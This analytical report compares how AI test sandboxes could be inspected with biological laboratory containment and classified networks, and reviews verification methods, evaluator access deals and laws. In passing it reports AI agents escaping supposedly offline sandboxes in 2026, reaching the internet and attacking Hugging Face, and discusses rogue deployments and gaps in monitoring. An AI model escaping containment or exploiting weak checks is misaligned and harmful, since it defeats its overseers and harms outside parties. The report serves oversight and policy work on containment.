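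Researchers who study international agreements on AI have thought in more detail about what inspectors might install. They want to know whether a government is secretly training a powerful model on thousands of chips for months, and they assume that it may try hard to hide this. Checking a sandbox is a different problem, but some of their methods would help.

The simplest method is a site visit. Scher and Thiergart write that governments could immediately begin sending inspectors into data centres to count the chips and install security cameras, so that nobody could move chips unseen. At an isolated test site, similar cameras could show whether anyone had touched the cabling since the last visit, which would let inspectors rely on their findings for longer.

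Scher and Thiergart also discuss locating chips by timing their replies to messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time must be less than 150 kilometres from the server. An inspector who had approved one test site could use this to check that a test had not moved to a distant one. But if somebody extracted the chip's private key, a machine elsewhere could answer in its place.

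*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features in the chips, such as attestation. Two use added equipment: network taps that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as electrical power. The other three rely on whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

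Inspectors could use the power sensors to check whether the operator's declared jobs account for all the computing done. A thousand chips running for a 30-day month provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the declared jobs need only 700,000, inspectors would have to ask what the other 20,000, equivalent to about 28 chips running all month, were for. This check may be precise enough to find a secret training run, but an agent breaking into a website needs far less computing, and its power use would be too small to distinguish from the check's margin of error.

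Network taps are better suited to checking isolation, since they could record all network traffic leaving a test site. If Irregular's test machines had been behind a tap with an alarm for unexpected destinations, the first connection to a real company could have set it off. Encryption would hide the content of the messages unless inspectors had the keys, but any message leaving a test that is supposed to be offline is a failure.

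A tap on the traffic between chips can also reveal a company's models and data to inspectors. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to vet the devices and the analysis to run on computers that neither side can use to steal anything. They add that monitoring equipment could concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it.

Another proposal limits how much data can leave. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else, enough for text but too little to take part in a large training run. A slow connection would also make it harder to steal a model. At one million bits a second, copying out a model whose weights fill a trillion bytes would take:

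8,000,000,000,000 bits / 1,000,000 bits per second = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

The same connection could carry roughly 20,000 words of text a second, enough for the model to answer questions. It could also carry a 1,000-byte attack command in less than a hundredth of a second. The limit therefore helps keep the weights in but does almost nothing to stop an agent from acting on the outside world.

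Little of the more advanced equipment is ready. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they review to need years of research, although they think engineers could design and test one secure processor for attaching to existing chips in less than two years. They argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues, whose working paper had not been peer reviewed, consider the whistleblower programmes and interviews closest to ready. They expect that a government could get round the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Checking a company's sandbox should be easier, because the company is more likely to have made a mistake than to have tried to deceive inspectors, and ordinary network-monitoring equipment already exists.

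### How the methods compare

The methods can fill some of one another's gaps. Attestation can show that a machine is running the verified kernel, and a tap can show whether traffic left by a route the proof did not cover. The table assesses each method on the four questions of inspectability.

| Method | Is there something to measure? | Is there a pass mark? | Does the result stay true? | Can an outsider look? |
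|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Yes, a proof that a computer can recheck | The checker accepts the proof, but a person must judge the specification | Until someone changes the code or the hardware breaks an assumption | Easily if the code and proofs are public, as with seL4 |
| Remote attestation | Yes, a signed hash of the software that loaded | The hash matches that of the approved software | Until something changes the running system; a new report takes seconds | From anywhere, if the operator shares the approved software |
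| Physical separation | Yes, the cables, wireless parts and one-way links | No connection lets data out, apart from declared one-way links | Until someone moves a cable or carries in a device; cameras can help to show this | Only with entry to the building |
| Data-centre checks | Yes, the chips, network traffic and power use | The measurements match what the operator declared | While the equipment stays in place and nobody tampers with it | Only with entry, permission to install equipment and protection for company secrets |

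## Who may inspect AI isolation, and on what evidence

An American laboratory needs a federal certificate to hold Ebola virus, and federal inspectors can enter without notice and stop the work. An AI developer needs no comparable certificate to test a powerful model. Outsiders get access because the developer invites them or because one of a few new laws gives officials some access. How much they can achieve depends on whether they may enter, test the isolation boundary, publish their findings and stop the work.

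### What developers have promised

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, documents that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its document promises.

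Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for outside verification of containment, and each scored 25%. Anthropic mentioned independent audits but did not make them mandatory. OpenAI required independent security audits for models at its "High" capability level but gave no detail for "Critical", the level above. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

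Stelling and colleagues use "containment" to mean information security that stops a thief from taking a model or the model from copying itself out, so even a full score would not show that a company's sandbox works.

Some companies had made stronger promises on particular points. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, committed to yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework. Google DeepMind tied its security requirements to RAND's levels, which gives an auditor a published standard, at least for theft. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that staff had completed an isolation checklist without learning whether the sandbox was open. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median,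 so a lack of workable ideas does not fully explain the low scores.

The documents also change. In May 2026 OpenAI issued its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designed to meet the baseline requirements of several laws, including California's and the European Union's. Stelling and colleagues had found that some earlier revisions by developers weakened commitments with no clear justification. Without a log of changes, an outsider has to compare the old and new texts to find such revisions.

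### What the laws add

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework, and a developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a developer's framework doesn't promise an outside test of its sandbox, the developer doesn't break the framework by skipping one. The Act also doesn't create a team of inspectors to examine test environments.

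The European Commission has wider powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which require developers of the most powerful models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for them and their physical infrastructure. The Commission can demand documents, request access to source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. In serious cases it can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

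"Adequate" sets only a general standard, much like the American rule that containment must be "sufficient". American inspectors have a biosafety manual and checklists to help them interpret that rule, but no equivalent yet exists for sandboxes. The EU's powers mainly concern models as products, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. It is therefore uncertain how far the Commission's powers extend to tests of unreleased models, where several of the 2026 incidents happened.

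New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's Act, relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and California's SB 813 provides for a registry of auditors. An audit would come closest to a laboratory inspection if the auditor could try forbidden connections from inside the sandbox. An audit of documents alone would probably have passed the environments that Irregular had left open, because the documents described them as offline.

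Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for developers, argued in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control. That would undermine the European, Californian and New York rules, which depend on such claims. Apollo Research would benefit from wider access, but the summer's incidents support its argument, because both Anthropic and the contractor that built its test environment believed the environment was closed.

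Officials can also act after a failure. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of AI developers. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records that no evaluator has seen, but it usually takes years and comes too late to protect the victims.

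### Evaluators inside the companies

Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let METR, an outside evaluator, examine how they used AI internally. For the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), they gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than evaluators had previously received. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (copies or agents running outside the developer's control), but not robust ones. The warning was reasonable, since OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet in May, but it was about agents in general, and METR did not identify the faulty package service.

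In September Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. On 29 September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which developers work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced its arrangements for independent evaluators on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks,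 incidents or company practices. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit at this level, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

Another evaluator, Accenture, has a closer commercial relationship with Anthropic. The two have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, as Tom's Guide reports. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer. Accenture may do honest work, but its position resembles that of Defra,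 which had a stake in the Pirbright site it inspected.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows what each will examine.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
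| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of its monitors is agreed in outline | METR sets its priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

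None of the four projects tests whether a sandbox holds. The closest is METR's planned study of the monitors, which would be like checking a laboratory's alarms but not its walls.

The terms also fall short of Altman's pledge. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approved Transluce's staff and will decide on any request for more access, though Transluce will publicly report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Such models were responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face, so an evaluator under the same terms could have studied them but not published the results.

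Access to staff is limited too. Apollo Research's evaluators must tell OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee it has not pre-approved, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed forbidden internet access in May, and an evaluator who could read the team's messages might have learned of it before the company's leaders did.

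According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

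OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but thinks the company is retreating from Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the reviewers of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him, calls the pledge "an awkward overpromise". He has reason to be critical of OpenAI, but the published terms support his view.

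Even generous access produces weak evidence if evaluators can't work through the material. After six days at OpenAI, the reviewers of the Hugging Face attack reported that they had relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. A sandbox test would avoid much of this problem, because a forbidden connection either succeeds or fails.

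### Comparison with the laboratory regime

The table compares the American select agent programme with the main arrangements for AI.

| Regime | Right of entry | Published pass marks | Frequency | May outsiders publish? | Power to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inspection of BSL-4 laboratories | Yes, without notice | A general duty and public checklists, with few figures | About one BSL-4 inspection per organisation in 2024; yearly tests by the laboratory | No, detailed findings are confidential | Yes |
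| METR at Anthropic | By agreement | None for isolation | Continuing while the agreement lasts | Yes, with narrow redactions | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | By agreement, with limits on staff and access | None for isolation | Pilots of six weeks and four months, for two of them | Partly, with redactions | No |
| EU AI Act | To documents and models, with little clarity on test sites | "Adequate" security | When the Commission decides | The Commission decides | Can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |
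| California's Act | No | The developer's own framework | No inspections | Developers must publish their frameworks | No, only fines |

AI evaluators can tell the public more than laboratory inspectors can, but they have much less power. If METR found an open sandbox at Anthropic, it could say so publicly, but Anthropic would decide whether to stop the test. At OpenAI, the closest thing to a power to suspend belongs to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the company it oversees. Transluce will give the committee its unredacted findings, and OpenAI's framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, allows the board to reverse management's decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, adds that state attorneys general secured commitments from OpenAI about such safety decisions when the company restructured.

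*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) proposes the select agent programme as a precedent for licensing AI developers. Anderson-Samways and Acharya note that the programme regulates research as well as finished products, so a similar scheme for AI would cover pre-release tests. They also found that it had suspended or revoked about ten registrations by 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, and they infer that risky practices would have continued without it. This is plausible, though part of their evidence comes from three former CDC officials who had worked with the programme.

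The programme does not delegate its inspections to outside firms, and Anderson-Samways and Acharya think well-trained federal inspectors with outside advice can handle a technical field. They acknowledge this may be harder for AI because governments have struggled to hire experts. They also think checklists catch known hazards well but uncertain ones poorly. The same would be true of a sandbox checklist, though even a simple one would have helped Irregular's customers.

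### Why developers limit access

Developers' main objection is commercial. According to CNA, Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Information that a company considers proprietary can also be relevant to a model's risks, which has led to disputes over redactions. Anthropic lists its computing use and training details as examples of commercially sensitive information.

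The risk of exposing trade secrets is a much weaker objection to inspecting isolation than to other kinds of evaluation. To test a sandbox, an inspector needs its network rules, a list of its credentials and permitted services, and permission to try to get out. None of these reveals how the company trained its model. An inspector could do the whole job without seeing the model's design, which Anthropic keeps even from METR. Federal inspectors already enter private laboratories and keep their findings confidential.

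Developers also worry about security, since every outside organisation with access is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key for publicly available models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce this risk by giving evaluators company devices and space on site, so that confidential material doesn't have to leave the building.

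Publishing a flaw before the developer has fixed it would also help attackers. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, therefore include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly accept such a delay when they report software flaws, but they set a deadline. Without one, the developer could keep the finding private for as long as the repair was unfinished.

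The third difficulty is that sandbox settings change too often for yearly inspections. Embedded evaluators partly solve this by staying on site. Mother Jones quotes METR's view that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". With that access, METR could repeat a sandbox check whenever the settings changed. But OpenAI has said its agreement with METR will be "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

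### A record of every run

An evaluator can't watch every test, so some of the evidence must be kept until someone asks for it. The SC Media column that proposed a dated record of each run also proposed two contract terms. The first would require a contractor to tell a customer about a serious defect in any environment the customer's tests had used, even if the contractor found it while working for someone else. The second would let the customer ask the contractor to check all its past runs against the faulty configuration.

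These terms would have helped in 2026, when Irregular's mistake affected several developers and Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for its own incidents. If each run had included a record of its network access, staff could have searched those records for open connections in minutes.

The record must show what the environment actually allowed. Anthropic believed its test machines were offline, so a record copied from its instructions to the model would have repeated the error. A program could instead attempt a forbidden connection at the start of each run and log the result.

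The records would be small. At 10 kilobytes each, about four pages of plain text, records for Anthropic's first search and its largest one would take up:

141,006 runs × 10 kilobytes ≈ 1.4 gigabytes

481 million transcripts × 10 kilobytes ≈ 4.8 terabytes

The first set would fit on a phone and the second on a single hard drive.

The developer could keep the records private and still let outsiders check them later. On the day of each run, it would send an outside body a hash of the record combined with a random number, so that nobody could use the hash to learn about the sandbox. If an inspector asked for the record a year later, the developer would hand over the record and the random number, and the inspector would recalculate the hash. A match would show that nobody had altered the record since the day of the run. This answers much of the objection about secrecy, and because a program can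 produce the records automatically, the method can also keep up with frequent changes.

The inspector needn't read every record. Suppose that 5% of them are false and the inspector checks 60 at random:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

The calculation assumes that the inspector can recognise a false record. A hash shows only that the record is unchanged, so a developer that wrote "offline" for a connected machine would pass this check. Remote attestation could confirm which software and settings the machine had loaded, and a network tap could show whether any traffic left. The developer might also omit some runs. An inspector could look for these by comparing the number of records with the cloud provider's bills for computing time, which the developer does not control.

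## Whether inspectability explains why biological containment has lasted

Inspectors visit BSL-4 laboratories, and pathogens have rarely escaped from them. This makes the laboratories an attractive model for AI isolation, but only if inspection, or the possibility of it, is one reason escapes have been rare.

### What has lasted

The US Army set up its biological warfare laboratories at Camp Detrick, now Fort Detrick, in 1943. *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*, by Barbeito and Kruse, describes a meeting there in April 1955, when 14 people from Camp Detrick and two other Army sites first gathered to discuss safety. They heard about a new line of Class III cabinets whose exhaust air passed through a filter and then an incinerator.

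Engineers tested the line by filling it with air containing 1% of a refrigerant gas, at about 750 pascals, and searching for leaks with a gas detector. They accepted no leak greater than 0.00000001 cubic centimetres a second, a rate that would take about three years to release one cubic centimetre. Staff had trouble meeting this limit.

A BSL-4 engineer today would recognise most of what the Army's safety staff discussed over the next ten years, including airlocks, tanks of disinfectant, sewage sterilisation and ventilated suits. BSL-4 laboratories have also become more common. SIPRI's *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen High-containment Laboratory Governance* cites a study that found 13 worldwide in 2000 and 110 in 2024, although counting methods differ, so the exact growth is uncertain.

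The Federal Select Agent Program reports that since it began in 2003, work with select agents in the laboratories it regulates has caused no deaths among laboratory workers, no known illness among the public, and no outbreaks in animals or plants. The regulator's own statement about workers covers only deaths, so it doesn't rule out infections they survived. In November 2009, for example, a USAMRIID researcher caught tularemia pneumonia from the bacterium she was studying. According to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Health and Safety Risks of the New USAMRIID High-Containment Facilities* (2010), she thought she had caught an illness from her children and waited about a week before seeing a doctor outside the institute. The institute's clinic later diagnosed the tularemia.

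The count also starts after the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five. Investigators believe the spores came from USAMRIID, and the FBI suspected a worker there who had access to them.

For BSL-4 laboratories alone, the record is too short to show that escapes are very rare. If eight organisations had held BSL-4 approval throughout the 22 years from 2003 to 2024, they would have accumulated 176 laboratory-years. By the rule of three, if none of them made anyone outside ill, the upper limit on the true rate is:

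3 / 176 ≈ 1.7% per laboratory per year

With eight laboratories, that would still allow about one such escape every seven years.

### The hypothesis

Inspectability may explain why biological containment has lasted, because technicians can measure its barriers. For example, they can measure how much pressure a sealed room loses in 20 minutes. Officials can set a limit on that loss, and an inspector can then fail a laboratory without having to persuade its engineers. If failure carries a penalty, a manager who wants to save money on maintenance knows that the next test may reveal the neglect.

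Repeated tests can also reveal decline before anything escapes. Suppose a room loses 150 pascals in one yearly test, 180 in the next and 210 in the one after, against a limit of 250. At that rate it would fail the test two years later. Its fans are still drawing air inward, so staff have time to repair the walls before a leak lets anything out.

If inspectability explains why biological containment has lasted, we would expect containment to have become reliable only after inspectors arrived, or at least to have improved noticeably then. We would also expect staff at sites closed to inspectors to neglect barriers that staff elsewhere maintain. Failures would be most common where the barrier is something nobody can measure, such as a worker's honesty. Isolation that depends on things nobody can measure would either fall out of use or fail often.

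### Containment before outside inspectors

Containment came before outside inspection, so outside inspection did not create it. The Army had a numerical pass mark for cabinets in 1955, when only people with secret clearance could attend its safety meetings. CDC and the National Institutes of Health first sent representatives to the meetings in 1964, after the organisers had removed classified material from the programme.

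Congress first regulated transfers of listed pathogens between laboratories in 1996, and in 2002 it required everyone who held them to register. GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007) reports that even then, federal officials aimed to inspect each laboratory once every three years, but no rule required them to. The Federal Select Agent Program began 48 years after that first safety meeting.

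Much of the improvement in safety also came earlier. Infections at the Army's institute fell over the decades from the 1940s, which the National Research Council credits to better practices, equipment and engineering. In 1960, Fort Detrick's safety staff attributed a significant drop in infections to improved experimental vaccines. Vaccines protect a worker even if the cabinet leaks, so part of the good record is not due to barriers.

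Measurement still mattered in those years. Before staff used live pathogens in a new production process, they tested the equipment for gas leaks and rehearsed many times with less dangerous bacteria. After someone dropped a glass culture dish and five people became infected with tularemia, two with symptoms, safety staff re-enacted the accident. They dropped 20 dishes of a substitute bacterium and found it in the air of a hallway 70 feet away. Fort Detrick then switched to plastic labware, which released less material when dropped.

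The safety division at Camp Detrick had 25 to 30 people, and Barbeito and Kruse call it the largest biological safety organisation assembled until then. Its staff did some of the work that inspectors do now, although they had the same employer as the researchers. A 1950s study with New York University failed to identify the main causes of infections, even though workers knew that nobody would punish them for reporting an exposure.

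Measurable barriers therefore helped the people who built them long before outsiders could check the results. Outside inspection may still help explain why laboratories have kept up their barriers since 2003. Besides suspending registrations, the Federal Select Agent Program had prevented about ten potentially hazardous experiments by late 2021, according to Anderson-Samways and Acharya.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

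In April and May 1979, anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that at least 68 people died. The source was Compound 19, a secret military site that produced anthrax and to which no outside inspector had access.

Accounts agree that a filter was missing from an exhaust vent but differ on why. Wampler and Blanton blame maintenance staff for failing to replace it. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* adds that staff had removed the filter because it was clogged, and that machines then ran for several hours without it. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, workers miscommunicated about a filter taken out for cleaning. The death toll is also disputed, partly because the KGB reportedly destroyed most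 of the hospital records.

A missing filter is easy to detect on site. Air meets almost no resistance in an empty frame, so a gauge comparing the pressure on the two sides would have read close to zero when the fans started. An interlock could have used that reading to keep the machines off.

The fault was very hard to establish from a distance. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and kept foreign investigators out. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time noticed nothing extraordinary. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review its evidence, and he doubted that spores had escaped from the site. As late as 1988 he called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible".

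In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson's team visited that year and the next, and saw signs of inhaled anthrax in victims' preserved tissue. Meselson's paper *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, and the wind had blown that way shortly before the outbreak. Meselson was able to confirm the fault only after 13 years and a change of government, although a technician at the vent could have seen it in minutes.

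Sverdlovsk fits the hypothesis, but not neatly. If the machines ran without the filter for only a few hours, a yearly inspection would almost certainly have missed it. But an inspector could have asked for a second filter in series, an alarm or a written handover between shifts, any of which might have prevented the release.

The absence of outside inspectors can't explain the Sverdlovsk accident by itself either. Camp Detrick in the 1950s was also a secret military site without outside inspectors, and nobody has reported an infection in the surrounding community. That record comes from the Army, though, and the Soviet government hid dozens of deaths at Sverdlovsk for years. Pirbright had regular inspections and still leaked. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events* describes Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state weapons programme since 1975, so there are few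 other cases to compare it with.

### Buildings and intentions

An inspector at Compound 19 could have measured the airflow, but that would not have revealed the purpose of the work. Intentions are hard to check in legitimate laboratories too. The National Research Council concluded that no programme could stop every theft or misuse by a determined person with authorised access. It is also hard to count what such a person might take. When USAMRIID checked its whole inventory from November 2008, staff found 9,079 vials that were not in its database, including 141 that contained select agents or toxins.

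Governments faced the problem of intent on a larger scale when they tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. They negotiated for six and a half years and produced a 218-page draft. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it in a speech reproduced in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001).

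Mahley said that the ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so companies make them in a limited number of recognisable plants that inspectors can list and visit. But almost any biological facility of reasonable size could do weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and said that the list kept changing.

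Inspectors would therefore see only a sample of a sample. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant facilities, declares 500 of them, and receives 50 visits a year. If officials chose at random at both stages, the chance of a visit to any one facility in a year would be:

(500 / 10,000) × (50 / 500) = 0.5%

A government making weapons would also leave the site off its list, so the chance of a routine visit would be zero.

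Mahley went further, arguing that even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not provide useful, accurate or complete information. Others argued that visits could not establish a laboratory's purpose. A speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing noted that someone could use the same microbe and equipment to make a vaccine one day and a weapon the next. A Cato Institute critic argued that the difference came down to "a state of mind and intent". Edward Lacey, a State Department official, told Congress that only national intelligence could reliably detect cheating, according to International Information Programs (2001).

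Supporters of the draft hoped that declarations, visits and investigations of suspicious sites would make a government less confident of keeping a weapons programme hidden, though they did not expect visits to catch every cheat. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, by Whitehair and Brugger, cites an official close to the talks who said the United States was the only country there that did not support the text. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, wrote that her administration would have embraced it. The collapse therefore reflects one government's judgement as well as the difficulty of inspecting intent.

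Mahley's objections hardly apply to containment. A cracked drain leaks regardless of the laboratory's purpose, and there are few enough BSL-4 laboratories for inspectors to visit them all. This fits the hypothesis that containment has lasted because it can be inspected, since governments inspect walls and filters but could not agree on how to check what a laboratory's work is for. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for years.

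BSL-4 laboratories have also multiplied without routine international inspection. The practice can evidently spread without such inspection, although inspection might affect how well each laboratory maintains its barriers.

### Classified computer networks

If containment lasts because outsiders can inspect it, isolation that they cannot easily inspect should not last. Classified computer networks are a useful test because their boundaries depend heavily on software, and governments have maintained them for decades. In the United States, SIPRNet, which carries information up to the Secret level, and JWICS, which carries Top Secret information, both date from about the early 1990s.

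These networks have their own computers, but their encrypted traffic can cross shared lines. Gateways also let selected files pass between networks with different levels of secrecy. The boundary therefore consists of equipment, encryption, access permissions and rules about what people may carry in and out. It is easier to inspect than a sandbox in a shared data centre because inspectors can trace some of the cables and count the gateways.

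Governments check these systems through accreditation. Before a computer system connects, security staff test it and an official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The approval has traditionally lasted about three years, or until a major change. In 1983 the US Defense Department published a scale for grading computer security, known as the Orange Book. The top grade required formal proofs to support the system's design. Few products earned it, and the department abandoned the scale about two decades later, but accreditation continued.

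Classified American networks have had serious breaches. In 2008 malware spread from a flash drive into classified military networks, and the Pentagon took more than a year to remove it. The soldier Chelsea Manning copied hundreds of thousands of documents from classified systems and leaked them in 2010. Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator rights at the National Security Agency, took a large collection of secret files in 2013. In 2023 police arrested Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard who had posted secret documents in an online chat group.

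The isolation of classified networks has lasted without strong outside inspection, though with a worse safety record than the one American regulators report for laboratories. Durability includes both a practice's persistence and its safety record, and classified networks show that a practice can persist despite a poor record.

However, the record is weaker evidence about software than it seems. In all four cases, the malware or the secrets crossed the boundary on removable media or with people who were allowed inside. A perfect test of the network rules would have missed these routes. Governments may also have failed to notice or disclose intrusions over the network itself.

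Classified networks also face foreign intelligence services trying to get in, and their owners must give many people access. BSL-4 laboratories admit far fewer people, and the pathogens inside don't plan escapes. Some of the difference between their containment records would probably remain even if both boundaries were equally easy to inspect.

Accreditors of classified networks belong to the government whose systems they approve, so they are more like Camp Detrick's safety division than an outside inspector. Both examples suggest that an organisation can maintain isolation through its own checks if it badly wants to. A government has a strong incentive to do so because a leak from a classified network exposes its own secrets, but when an AI agent breaks out of a test, much of the damage may fall on another company, as it did at Hugging Face.

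### Other explanations

Legal compulsion is the most obvious alternative explanation. American laboratories maintain their barriers partly because operating without a certificate can lead to prosecution. But no national law required the Army's engineers to make their cabinets leak-tight in 1955. At Pirbright, Merial had a legal duty to contain the virus and the drains still leaked, so the law also needs a regulator who will enforce it. Leaking state secrets has long been a crime, which has helped keep classified networks separate but has not prevented leaks.

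Laboratories also have little to gain from letting a pathogen out, and their staff would often be the first to fall ill. This explains why people at Camp Detrick worked so hard on containment when no outsider was inspecting them. But people can gain from neglect even when nobody wants an escape. Leaving the clay pipes at Pirbright in place saved money, and restarting the machines at Sverdlovsk kept production going. Where someone wanted to get material out, as with the anthrax letters and the leaks from classified networks, good engineering gave little protection.

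AI developers have stronger reasons to weaken a boundary than laboratories do, and AI agents may look for a way out themselves. If biological containment has lasted in large part because laboratories have little reason to weaken it, AI isolation would be harder to sustain even with equally good inspection.

Reform after accidents is the explanation that best fits the history of laboratories. Fort Detrick changed its laboratory ware after someone dropped a dish. At Plum Island, an American laboratory for animal diseases, staff found that airflow could carry foot-and-mouth virus to cattle in another part of the building, and later work showed that they had to maintain pressure differences between zones. Congress tightened the law after the anthrax letters, and Britain changed its regulator after Pirbright.

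After Sverdlovsk, by contrast, the Soviet government hid the cause and opened a new anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. According to Wampler and Blanton, the strain produced there was three times as lethal. An accident leads to reform only if someone can establish what happened and is free to publish it. Inspectability may therefore help containment last by making accidents easier to investigate, even when inspections don't prevent them.

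| Explanation | Camp Detrick, 1950s | Sverdlovsk, 1979 | US select agent laboratories since 2003 | Classified networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectability | Partly fits: pass marks, but no outside inspectors | Fits, though a yearly visit would probably have missed the fault | Fits | Fits the breaches but not the persistence |
| Legal compulsion | Does not fit: no national law | Unclear: the treaty banned the work, but secrecy prevented enforcement | Fits | Fits the persistence but not the breaches |
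| Little to gain from an escape | Fits | Explains why nobody intended the release, but not the neglect | Fits | Fits: some people wanted to take secrets out |
| Reform after accidents | Fits | Fits: secrecy prevented public reform | Fits | Partly fits: restrictions followed breaches, but leaks continued |

The evidence suggests that inspectability is one reason biological containment has lasted, though not the reason it began. It probably helps laboratories maintain their walls, fans and filters after the designers have gone, because a decline in any of these produces a bad test result. It does much less to control what workers intend or what they carry out of the building.

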